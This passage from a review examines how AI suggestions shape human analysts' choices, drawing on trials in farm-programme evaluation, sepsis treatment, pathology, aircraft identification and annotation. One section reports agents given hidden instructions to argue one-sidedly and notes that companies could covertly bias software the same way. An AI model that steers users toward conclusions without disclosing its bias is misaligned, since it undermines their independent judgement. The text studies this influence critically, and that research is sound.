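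TecnoAndroid reports a p-value for the overall measure of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics. These values can't come from comparing 54% with 36% alone, because a simple one-tailed test of that difference, with about 25 people in each group, gives roughly 0.10.

Both published p-values are one-tailed, so they count only results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed values would be about twice as large, and neither would fall below the conventional 0.05 threshold. The main model estimates an effect of 17 points, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +40 points. The trial is therefore consistent with either no direct effect on the recommendation or a large one.

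The effect was likely to be smaller at this stage because the analysts already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with when they made the recommendation. As with the operator who suspends an account only when she is 80% sure of an attack, the agent's advice was likely to change the outcome mainly when the estimate was near the threshold. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. They found a difference of 23 points (p = 0.110).

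By design, the comparison also leaves out most of the agent's influence. A separate coin flip set each of the agent's five preferences, so an agent that favoured rolling out was no more likely than any other to have favoured the earlier options that make the programme look good. Any effect the agent had on the estimate beforehand therefore averages out between the two groups, and the difference between 54% and 36% reflects only the last piece of advice.

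The researchers looked for that earlier influence in an exploratory analysis. Using only the options the agents favoured on the four analytic choices, they could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. This suggests that the agents affected the recommendation mainly through the estimate. It is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, because the agents' favoured options could combine in sixteen ways and the analysis covered at most 50 people. A model fitted to so few people will look too accurate if the researchers test it on those same people.

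### How far the result extends

The researchers deliberately used instructions to strengthen the agents' preferences. Without them, an agent might mention both options or argue for one less strongly, so 86% is a poor forecast for ordinary offices. The figure shows how much an agent can influence an analysis when it consistently presents one side. A company could write similar instructions to make its software favour certain conclusions.

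The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and KIberblick reports that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Someone who had worked for the cooperative for ten years would probably have had firm views on whether to count hectares or costs. The client was also fictional, so nobody had to defend the result to farmers who would lose their advisers. Being new to farming and having a fictional client probably made participants more willing to follow the path the agent favoured. The trial used only one task and one model, so it can't show how much more willing.

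Every participant's agent favoured an option. No group had an agent that set out both sides, and no group got its advice from a human colleague. KIberblick compares the result to the anchoring that happens in meetings when the first person to speak names a figure. The trial can't rule out that a confident colleague arguing for one option would have been just as persuasive.

Eleven more analysts took part without an agent, and their results look like a strong argument for using one:

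| | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Made serious methodological errors | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |

But the eleven chose to work without an agent, and Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average, which may be why they were slower and made more errors. Agents may well save time and prevent blunders, but the researchers would have had to assign them at random to show it.

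All three authors list an Anthropic affiliation and studied an Anthropic product. The finding makes the agent look persuasive and the analysts' oversight look weak, so the company has reasons to like and to dislike it. The bigger concern is that Anthropic also wrote the hidden instructions, ran the model and judged which options were defensible. Other researchers could repeat the trial with another company's agent. Zhang and Coston, of the University of California, Berkeley, cite the result as a reason for their own study but didn't try to reproduce it.

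The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. Registering late hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it matters more for a p-value of 0.069, which a small change in the model could move across the significance threshold.

### Is it a loss of judgement to accept a good argument?

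TecnoAndroid objects that analysts can follow a convincing, methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual autonomy. Experts take advice all the time, and an analyst who adopts difference-in-differences after hearing a better argument for it has acted reasonably and learned something. On this view, the 60% who switched could have done so because they were open-minded.

The objection is right that none of these choices, taken alone, was an error. But in about 72 of every 100 decisions, the same analyst would have accepted the opposite case, and found it convincing, if the coin had landed the other way. If a person accepts whichever of two arguments she happens to hear, her acceptance is weak evidence about which option suits the problem.

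An analyst can safely follow the agent's suggestion when choosing between two equally good charting programs, but yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost answer different questions. A cooperative that is short of land needs to know its yield per hectare, while one that is short of cash needs to know its yield per unit of cost. The analyst's job is to find out which measure matters to the client, and a coin flip can't determine that.

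A person can exercise that judgement and still take the agent's option. Before Turner puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusions. An analyst could accept the agent's case for yield per hectare and tell the cooperative that the estimate is 5.2%, but only 3.2% if it cares about costs. She would have done her job well, even though the trial would count her as a follower.

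The agents made this standard hard to meet. KIberblick reports that they seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and that participants often didn't ask. The 39% of decisions in which people neither took a side nor asked about alternatives are therefore better evidence of lost judgement than the 86%. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because some participants may have thought through the alternative without typing anything. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or merely went along.

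### When many teams share one model

In the trial, coin flips decided which options each agent favoured, so the agents' influence pushed the fifty analyses in different directions. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, as in ordinary use, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If the agent's own preferences influence analysts, they will mostly push everyone in the same direction.

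Teams that share an agent can then seem to confirm each other's conclusions, like the two colleagues who read the same A-first list. Suppose ten teams study the same programme and each has to choose between two outcome measures, one of which is yield per hectare. If each team were equally likely to choose either measure, all ten would agree about once in 500 times. If all ten used an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and each followed it 92% of the time, all ten would choose that measure about 43% of the time. The 92% comes from strengthened preferences, so the real figure is probably lower. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* reports the same concern, that such teams' conclusions could look independent but depend on one model's preferences.

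In 2024, before the Anthropic trial, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett warned of "monocultures of knowing", in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI (*Doing more but learning less*, 2024). Scientists would then believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI can test. The trial suggests that research could also narrow when people keep asking their own questions, because the agent can influence how they answer them. The trial's researchers, quoted in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, warn that preferences nobody chose could shape policy and the direction of research.

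Using several models could help, provided that they have different preferences. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), three models chose how to calculate the statistical uncertainty for published economic and social research designs. Their answers split on three papers with competing defensible methods, but all three agreed on a fourth, where one approach was plainly invalid. The researchers picked the first three papers because two of the models had already disagreed on them, so the results don't show how often models disagree in general. They do show that comparing a second model's answer can reveal a choice that the first made without comment.

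Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk, such as the risk to a child if a welfare agency takes no action. In past records, some children look safe because the agency helped their families. A model trained on all the records will underestimate the danger to similar children who get no help. Without guidance in the prompt, none of the first six models tested dealt with this problem in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Among five newer models, 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses did. Failing to deal with it was a mistake rather than a defensible choice. Changing models would often fail to reveal the mistake, because two teams comparing results from different companies' models could easily have found that they agreed.

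When Zhang and Coston's prompts specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses used a suitable method. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* reports findings consistent with this for agents whose prior beliefs affect their analysis.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers gave agents a medical dataset and let them choose the analysis. The researchers then narrowed the task by asking for the total effect of an exposure on disease and pointing out that follow-up visits and medication use came after the exposure. Adjusting for medication that the exposure made necessary can hide part of the harm. They concluded that the agents' prior beliefs affect an analysis when the task leaves them discretion. The ten teams in the example would therefore depend less on their shared model if each had agreed with the cooperative, before opening the software, whether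 the cooperative was short of land or cash.

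## Does guidance change what analysts examine?

The agents in the farm trial influenced analysts by arguing for a method, and the researchers counted how often the analysts adopted it. Guidance can also influence an operator who rejects it. Suppose the console in the mail-forwarding case suggests checking the employee's laptop. The operator checks its records, finds nothing unusual and dismisses the suggestion. She would look independent in a log of accepted suggestions, but she could have spent those fifteen minutes looking for a second compromised account.

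To detect this kind of influence, researchers have to compare people with and without guidance. They can record what each person opens and which unsuggested options they choose.

### Do people with guidance look at more?

Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, gave 87 people a dataset about online customers and asked which of its 33 attributes (table columns) helped explain sales revenue. Participants had to choose 5 to 15 attributes and draw charts for an imaginary boss. The researchers recruited them from a US university's mailing lists, and all but two were under 35, so the sample is closer to students than to working analysts.

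The study had five groups of 17 or 18 people. Four groups had a button that suggested one attribute at a time, up to ten times, and the fifth had no button. The suggestions came from the same list of ten, in random order. The researchers considered seven of the ten relevant to the task and three irrelevant. They told one group that the suggestions came from an AI model, another that they came from a well-regarded expert, and a third that they came from a group of analysts in their own organisation. They told the fourth group nothing about the source. All the figures in the table are medians.

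| Stated source | Attributes examined | Suggestions requested | Attributes chosen | Suggested, then chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Expert | 20 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Group of analysts | 25 | 3 | 7 | 1.5 |
| None stated | 20.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 3 |
| No guidance | 16 | – | 6 | – |

All four groups with guidance examined more attributes than the group without it, but the researchers reported no significance test for this. They did test the number of attributes chosen, and found that people who received suggestions from an unnamed source chose more than people who received none (p = 0.001).

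Accepted suggestions account for only part of the increase. People who thought the guidance came from an expert chose three more attributes than people without guidance, but typically accepted only one suggestion. This comparison of medians is rough, but it indicates that guidance also affected choices about attributes it never mentioned.

Narechania and colleagues had predicted longer lists because they expected guidance to make people less uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how unevenly people spread their clicks and other actions over the attributes, and it hardly differed between the two groups (p = 0.34). Another possible explanation for longer lists is that a stream of suggestions makes a long list seem normal.

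The test counted relevant and irrelevant choices alike, so a longer list wasn't necessarily better. Accepting suggestions was still better than choosing attributes at random, because 70% of the suggestions were relevant, compared with 42% of all attributes.

An earlier, larger experiment also measured the variety of what participants found. Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, analysed the work of 392 people recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. Participants saw a map of a fictional city with 2,000 social media posts shown as points, and had up to ten minutes to tag the posts about an epidemic. Hovering over a point showed the post's full text. After a participant tagged three posts, the software highlighted ten others it predicted would be relevant, and it updated these after every tag.

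About 36% of the posts were about illness in the easy version, compared with about 9% in the hard version, where the software's suggestions were also less accurate. Participants still used suggestions slightly more often in the hard version, in 57% of their actions compared with 50% (p = 0.039). If they had ignored the highlights and tagged relevant posts at random, they would have chosen a suggested post about 1% of the time in the easy version and at most 6% in the hard one. Coincidence may therefore explain some of the difference between the versions, but very little of how often participants used suggestions overall.

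Participants rarely accepted a bad suggestion. In the easy version, 1.5% of the suggested posts they tagged were irrelevant, compared with 3.0% in the hard one. They could check a post by reading a sentence or two, so the software strongly influenced where they looked but had little effect on how they judged what they found.

People with suggestions also tagged more relevant posts and found a median of 16 different symptoms, compared with 14 for people without suggestions (p = 0.005). Part of this difference arises because someone who tags more posts will usually come across more symptoms. There was no sign that the suggestions narrowed the search. The two groups explored similar parts of the map, though people without suggestions concentrated slightly more on one corner.

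This result is surprising because the software offered the "more like this" guidance that Collins and colleagues warned about. A likely reason is that the software defined similarity loosely. It estimated each post's relevance from the 180 posts closest to it in meaning, out of only 2,000. An unguided participant using the search box has to think of the right word first. Ha and colleagues had the same problem when they labelled the data with a list of word stems, which at first missed a post about someone who had caught "the sweats".

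### What people said and what they did

In the attribute experiment, participants' opinions of guidance poorly predicted how they used it. People who received suggestions from an unnamed source rated their reliance on those suggestions at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet they chose 75% more attributes than people without guidance. As in the farm trial, people may not notice an influence that doesn't feel like following advice.

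The same people said afterwards that they would rely more on an expert or a group of analysts (6 out of 7 for each) than on an AI (4 out of 7). But participants who believed their guidance came from an AI asked for more suggestions than those who believed it came from humans. They also rated the guidance as adding more value (5, compared with 3 for each human source) but felt more regret about relying on it (5, compared with 2). The difference in regret was statistically significant in one of two regression models (p = 0.02) but not in the other (p = 0.08). Narechania and colleagues suggest that people may feel uneasy about being helped by a machine even when the help is the same.

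Distrust could also lead people to check more. Participants in the AI group interacted with the suggested attributes 31 more times after receiving them than before, compared with 12.5 for the group of analysts (p = 0.003). The researchers call this verification, but they counted selecting an attribute as an interaction, so some participants may have been using the suggestions rather than checking them. The AI group also asked for more suggestions, and dividing by the median number of requests reduces the difference to about 6 interactions per suggestion compared with 4.

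In the epidemic experiment, the researchers varied how much the software showed about its suggestions. Some participants saw plain dots, while others saw the software's confidence that each suggested post was relevant, the word that had most influenced its prediction, or both. The extra information did not significantly change how often people used suggestions, how many irrelevant ones they accepted, or how much they said they trusted the system.

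Trust was already high, with 71% agreeing that they had trusted the software throughout, so it had little room to rise. The post was also a better explanation than a keyword or a percentage, and it took only a moment to read. An operator who can't check a suggestion as quickly might pay more attention to the reasons given for it. Participants who reported more trust tended to use more suggestions, but the correlation was weak (0.31 in the easy version and 0.25 in the hard one), so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of behaviour.

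### When the suggestion arrives

The label on the guidance also affected when people asked for it. Those who expected suggestions from fellow analysts typically pressed the button within 17 seconds, before examining any attributes. Those who expected suggestions from an AI waited nearly three minutes and had interacted with attributes or charts 24 times by then. This gave them more chance to form their own view before seeing the suggestions, which the other group used as a starting point.

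In *A Wizard of Oz Study of Guidance Strategies and Dynamics*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2024) set out to examine the timing of guidance more closely, how well suggestions fit what the user is doing, and how misleading suggestions affect the user's confidence. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, does the work of the software. Twelve wizards and twelve users each worked with two partners, which produced 48 observations. The wizards watched the users analyse data and offered guidance whenever they thought it would help.

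The researchers made some of that guidance misleading without telling the wizards. A wizard who knew a suggestion was bad might hesitate or phrase it differently, and the user might notice. Keeping the wizards unaware made the bad advice look as sincere as the good advice, just as software presents wrong output to an operator in the same way as correct output.

The study can show how a user and a guide respond to each other, and Sperrle and colleagues used it to draw up recommendations for designers. It is less suited to isolating the effect of timing, because the wizards chose when to step in. If users ignored late suggestions, for example, the delay may have been the reason, or the wizards might have waited until the user was already committed to another idea. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomize the timing, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their agents'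 preferences.

### Treatments next to the recommended one

Advice can also influence experienced professionals in ways other than whether they accept it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, more than 90% of whom had worked in intensive care for over five years. The physicians read descriptions of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose a treatment for the next four hours.

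Each treatment combined one of four choices for fluids with one of three for vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, making twelve possible combinations. Every case also had a few conditional plans, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. Five sepsis specialists had rated all the options beforehand without seeing the software's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

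The software estimated the risk of death under each treatment from 100 similar past patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice:

- a single recommended treatment, the one with the lowest estimated risk;
- two or three options to consider, all with low estimated risk;
- one to three options to avoid, with the highest estimated risk.

Each physician dealt with four to six patients and received no advice on one of them, chosen at random. The decisions made without advice served as the comparison. Earlier advice may have influenced these decisions, because a physician could have seen advice on several patients before reaching the one without it. If so, the comparison would miss part of the software's effect.

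The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, in which the software did poorly. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, who chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time.

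To find out how physicians did better than the advice they received, Sivaraman and colleagues looked at where the chosen treatments lay on the grid. They called a treatment adjacent if it matched the advice on fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. The unaided rows in the table differ because they measured the distance from different advice in each. The last column shows the remainder.

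| | Treatment the software named | Adjacent treatment | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation: unaided | 8.0% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| One recommendation: with advice | 26.8% | 33.2% | 40.0% |
| Options to consider: unaided | 15.6% | 47.1% | 37.3% |
| Options to consider: with advice | 38.5% | 36.1% | 25.4% |

On average, the single recommendation seems to have had little effect on the share of adjacent treatments, because two opposite changes offset each other. The share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise wasn't significant by itself (p = 0.09). The difference between the two changes was significant (p < 0.001). In the cases with a poor recommendation, adjacent treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

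Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians reconsidered the case when the advice seemed wrong, and then adapted the advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. However, much the same pattern could appear if unsure physicians simply moved one step towards whatever the software recommends. Those who would have been one step away would choose the recommended treatment, and those who would have been two steps away would choose one next to it. Unaided physicians were already adjacent to the advice nearly twice as often in cases with good advice as in cases with poor advice. Moving one step would therefore tend to reduce adjacent choices when the advice was good and increase them when it was poor, even if nobody could tell the difference.

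That habit is a form of anchoring. It would have helped here because the best treatment was often next to the one the software wrongly suggested. If the software's error had been larger, the same step could have led physicians away from the best treatment.

The physicians' accounts fit both explanations. Those who received a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that the advice had made them second-guess their plan, and also more likely to say that it had given them their initial plan. The researchers added the analysis of the grid after collecting the data, to explain their main result, so its findings need testing in a new experiment.

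The indirect influence is especially clear for conditional plans, which the software could never recommend because its model covered only the twelve basic treatments. For one patient, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, physicians chose the plan with a conditional vasopressor 24 percentage points more often when they had a single recommendation than when they had no advice. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because there were only about 37 unaided decisions per patient. A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would have classed their choices of this plan as rejections.

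### How a suggestion widens or narrows a search

A suggestion widens a search when it leads the operator to something she wouldn't have considered. The epidemic experiment is the best evidence that this can help, since people with suggestions found more kinds of symptoms. The sepsis experiment shows that a wider search can also lead to worse choices. In cases where the treatments listed by the software were poor, physicians who saw the list chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians.

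Guidance narrows what operators consider when it replaces something they would otherwise have considered. The clearest evidence comes from the software's list of treatments to avoid. When that list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1% (p = 0.015). The list of options to consider may have had a milder narrowing effect, because physicians chose adjacent treatments less often when they saw it (p = 0.058).

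A search can also become both wider and shallower. In the attribute experiment, people with suggestions from an unnamed source performed about as many actions as people without guidance (medians of 141 and 145.5) but spread them over more attributes, with roughly seven actions per attribute instead of nine. A wider, shallower search suits an operator looking for a second compromised account, but it could hurt one who has to understand a single complicated alert.

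Designers can choose what effect guidance should have. In the paper on their Lotse library, Sperrle and colleagues advise designers to consider different strategies, including reinforcing what the user is doing, branching out from it and offering useful surprises. For example, the same software could suggest five more sign-ins from the suspicious country or one mailbox that nobody has checked.

The choice matters even more for teams, because guidance can widen each analyst's search and still reduce what the team finds together. Suppose two analysts each have time to examine 16 of the 33 attributes. If they choose at random, together they will cover about 24. If the software gives both the same ten suggestions and they choose the other six at random, they will cover only about 20. If the same ten suggestions instead add to each analyst's usual 16, they will cover about 31. If they examine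 only 16 each but the software suggests a different ten to each analyst, they will cover about 26, slightly more than without guidance.

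## How often do operators accept a wrong suggestion, and when is following reasonable?

In the farm trial, an analyst could follow the agent every time without making a mistake, because both options were defensible. Most operators risk a mistake if they always follow suggestions. In the mail-forwarding case, for example, if an attacker controls the account and the operator accepts the card's recommendation of "false positive", the attacker keeps control.

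Published rates for accepting wrong suggestions run from about 4% to about 70%. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers divided by.

### Out of how many?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, so an overestimate can lead a laboratory to trust a false negative. The experts first made their estimates without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

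In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong with the AI. Such a reversal could happen only when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right alone, but the 560 also include assessments that didn't meet both conditions. If 100 of them did (an invented number), the 38 reversals would be 38% of the cases in which one could happen.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. A statistical model of the same rounds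 gives rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

The second pair of figures is about twice the first because the model includes only rounds with wrong AI advice. The first pair appears to cover all the easy rounds with AI advice, and about half of that advice was right. Even the higher figures probably understate how easily people were misled, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change their answer. This probably happened more often among the public, who got 52% of the practice rounds right (about chance), than among the cadets, who got 77% right.

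The acceptance rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted 18% of the figures with a mistake such as a confused digit, and about 23% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They accepted 69% when spotting the error required understanding the rules about which emissions count.

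| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right judgements overturned | All assessments with AI | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to a wrong AI answer | Easy rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% cadets, 9.0% public |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to a wrong AI answer | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% cadets, 18.2% public |
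| Beck and colleagues | Wrong figures accepted | Wrong figures of one kind | 18% to 69% |

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because they are fractions of different things. Even matching rates may be a coincidence, because the rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues take it as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust that their 7% lies within the 6–11% an earlier review found in other medical specialties, but careful doctors whose software is often wrong can produce the same 7% as careless doctors whose software is usually right.

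### Would the operator have been wrong anyway?

A pathologist who estimates 22% today may estimate 28% two weeks later, even without AI help. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 cases in which an expert moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one with the AI.

The experts' estimates improved on average with AI, even though those counts make the software look slightly harmful. Without time pressure, the estimates were on average 13.6 percentage points from the true value when the experts worked alone and 11.7 when they used AI. Both results are possible because an AI can bring most estimates closer to the true value and still push some across a threshold in the wrong direction.

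The annotation experiment has a similar gap, because every participant saw suggestions. A participant who didn't know which emissions to count might well have copied the wrong figure without a suggestion.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A randomised comparison avoids this problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without its advice, and everyone could choose not to answer.

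The three largest experiments also varied whether participants were paid for accuracy. The table below shows results per 100 questions for the experiment in which participants could choose whether to ask the AI and saw a reminder of any payment with every question. The "wrong" column is the remainder.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 28 | 40 | 32 |
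| AI available, no payment for accuracy | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 16 | 76 | 8 |

The number of right answers fell from 28 to 11 with the AI, so people must have given up at least 17 answers that they would have got right alone, though some of those would have been lucky guesses. If the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the number of right answers would have stayed at 28.

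Participants in the payment groups won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. On average, people without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 36 cents.

Removing the choice to ask for advice made little difference. When the advice appeared automatically in the last experiment, the share of questions that unpaid participants declined fell from 35% to 1%. In an earlier experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

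These results come from questions chosen so that the software would get them wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, it would often be an improvement, since they would be giving a correct answer instead.

### Moving part of the way

The pathologists often moved towards the AI's estimate without adopting it, which is anchoring. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. With those weights, an expert whose first estimate was 20% would move to about 29% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%. If the true value was 20%, this would count as a reversal because her estimate crossed the 25% threshold. An expert who started at 10% would move further, to about 23%, but this would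 not count as a reversal because 23% is still below the threshold.

This distinction helps explain the results for time pressure. The experts assessed half the images with a 10-second countdown, and reversals occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and the estimates in the reversals were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Time pressure seems to have made the errors more severe but not more frequent. The evidence on severity is thin, because the errors varied widely and there were only 19 in each group.

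### When the software stays silent

None of these experiments measured errors of omission, such as missing an attack that triggered no alert. Researchers have studied these errors for longer in breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Earlier studies had found that the software helped or made no difference on average. But in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) report that in their own analyses, the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases.

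They suggest three ways in which a reader could miss a cancer because of the software:

- She searches the image less thoroughly.
- She treats the absence of a mark as evidence that the woman is healthy, and cancels a recall she had already decided on. The screening procedure forbade this, because the software was supposed to draw attention to suspicious areas and not to rule anything out.
- She becomes less cautious about borderline features, and waits for the software to mark one before she recalls the woman.

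Overload can have the same effect even on a reader who doesn't trust the software. Making the software more sensitive usually adds false alarms, and dismissing them leaves her less time for the rest of the image. She may then miss a cancer even when the software's marks are correct. Alberdi and colleagues found that some of the harmful effects could occur among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, so telling such readers to be less complacent would not help much.

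An operator may have good reason to trust the software when it marks nothing, and still miss important cases. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and eight of them have cancer. The software marks nothing on 600 of the mammograms, and two of those 600 women have cancer. Of the women with unmarked mammograms, 99.7% don't have cancer, but a reader who skips those mammograms will miss a quarter of the women who do.

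### When does an override help?

An operator who checks suggestions can make two kinds of mistake, and a simple formula shows how they combine. Suppose the software is right with probability *p*. The operator corrects a fraction *r* of its errors and wrongly overrides a fraction *f* of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The first term covers the correct answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the errors she puts right.

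Suppose the software grades 900 of 1,000 incidents correctly, and an operator corrects half of its 100 errors, which adds 50 correct grades. If she also wrongly overrides 5% of the correct grades, she loses 45, and the joint accuracy is 90.5%. If she wrongly overrides 6%, she loses 54, and the joint accuracy falls to 89.6%, below the 90% the company would get by accepting every grade.

Her overrides fix as many errors as they introduce when *f* = *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 5.6% in this example. If the software were right 70% of the time, she could wrongly override 21% of its correct answers before her overrides did more harm than good. If it were right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.5%. As software improves, an operator has to override it much more selectively to improve the results.

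Neither the agreement rate nor the number of overrides shows whether she is selective enough. Each operator in this table overrides 100 of the 1,000 grades, so each agrees with the software 90% of the time:

| Errors corrected, out of 100 | Correct grades overridden, out of 900 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 0 | 100 | 80% |

The third operator chooses at random which suggestions to override. A manager who saw only the logs could not distinguish her from the first operator. Similarly, the 89% positive response that Freitas and Gharib reported for Microsoft's system could come from very good operators or very poor ones.

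The formula also shows why a habit that works with one system can fail with another. In the annotation experiment, people with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. But four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored them were wrong. Suppose a sceptic corrects 70% of errors and overrides 20% of correct answers, while an enthusiast corrects 60% and overrides 10%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If the software is right 90% of the time, the sceptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%.

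Measuring accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but mistakes are rarely equally harmful. The operator who gained 50 correct grades and lost 54 did well if the 50 were real attacks the software had dismissed and the 54 each left an employee without email for an hour.

### Justified and unjustified reliance

Relying on the software is justified when the operator has good reason, from what she knows or could easily check, to expect it to do at least as well as she would. The outcome of one case doesn't show whether she had good reason. Software with a good record on similar incidents can still be wrong, and an operator who accepts "false positive" for every alert because her shift is ending will usually be right if most alerts are false positives.

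Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and asking an AI about a film is reasonable if it usually works. The researchers also tried three newer models, which were often right on all but the hardest question. The participants' high confidence is harder to defend, and so is giving up an answer they remembered for one they couldn't check.

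Participants in the aircraft experiment had less excuse for accepting wrong advice on the easy rounds, where all the features they needed were visible on the screen and they had a guide to compare them with. However, they had only seconds to look.

The cadets showed one sign of sensible reliance. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. For the public, the description made almost no difference. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description did not indicate whether to trust it, but the participants had no reason to suspect that.

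The same standard applies to anchoring. If the operator's and the software's errors are independent, equally large on average and equally likely to be too high or too low, the operator should give each estimate a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the pathologists' weight of 0.44 on the AI was not obviously too high. If the software's typical error is twice as large as the operator's, she should give its estimate a weight of only 0.2, and if it is half as large, a weight of 0.8. The pathologists gave the AI less weight when its estimate was worse than their own, but it still influenced them.

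### Who resists wrong suggestions?

Expertise seems to help, as more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale for each step up across four experience bands. The measure is flawed because it counts any change of estimate as reliance, even a move away from the AI. Less reliance also isn't always better, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced doctors may underuse good advice.

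The West Point result is limited evidence for the effect of training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also better at the task and knew more about AI. The statistical model adjusts for measured differences such as these, but it can't show that military education caused the remaining gap. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure is a poor measure of distrust of AI because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and needed no change.

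*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. The survey suggests that many participants in the remaining studies had no reason to check carefully. But expertise and motivation usually occur together in such studies, so it's hard to tell which one protects people.

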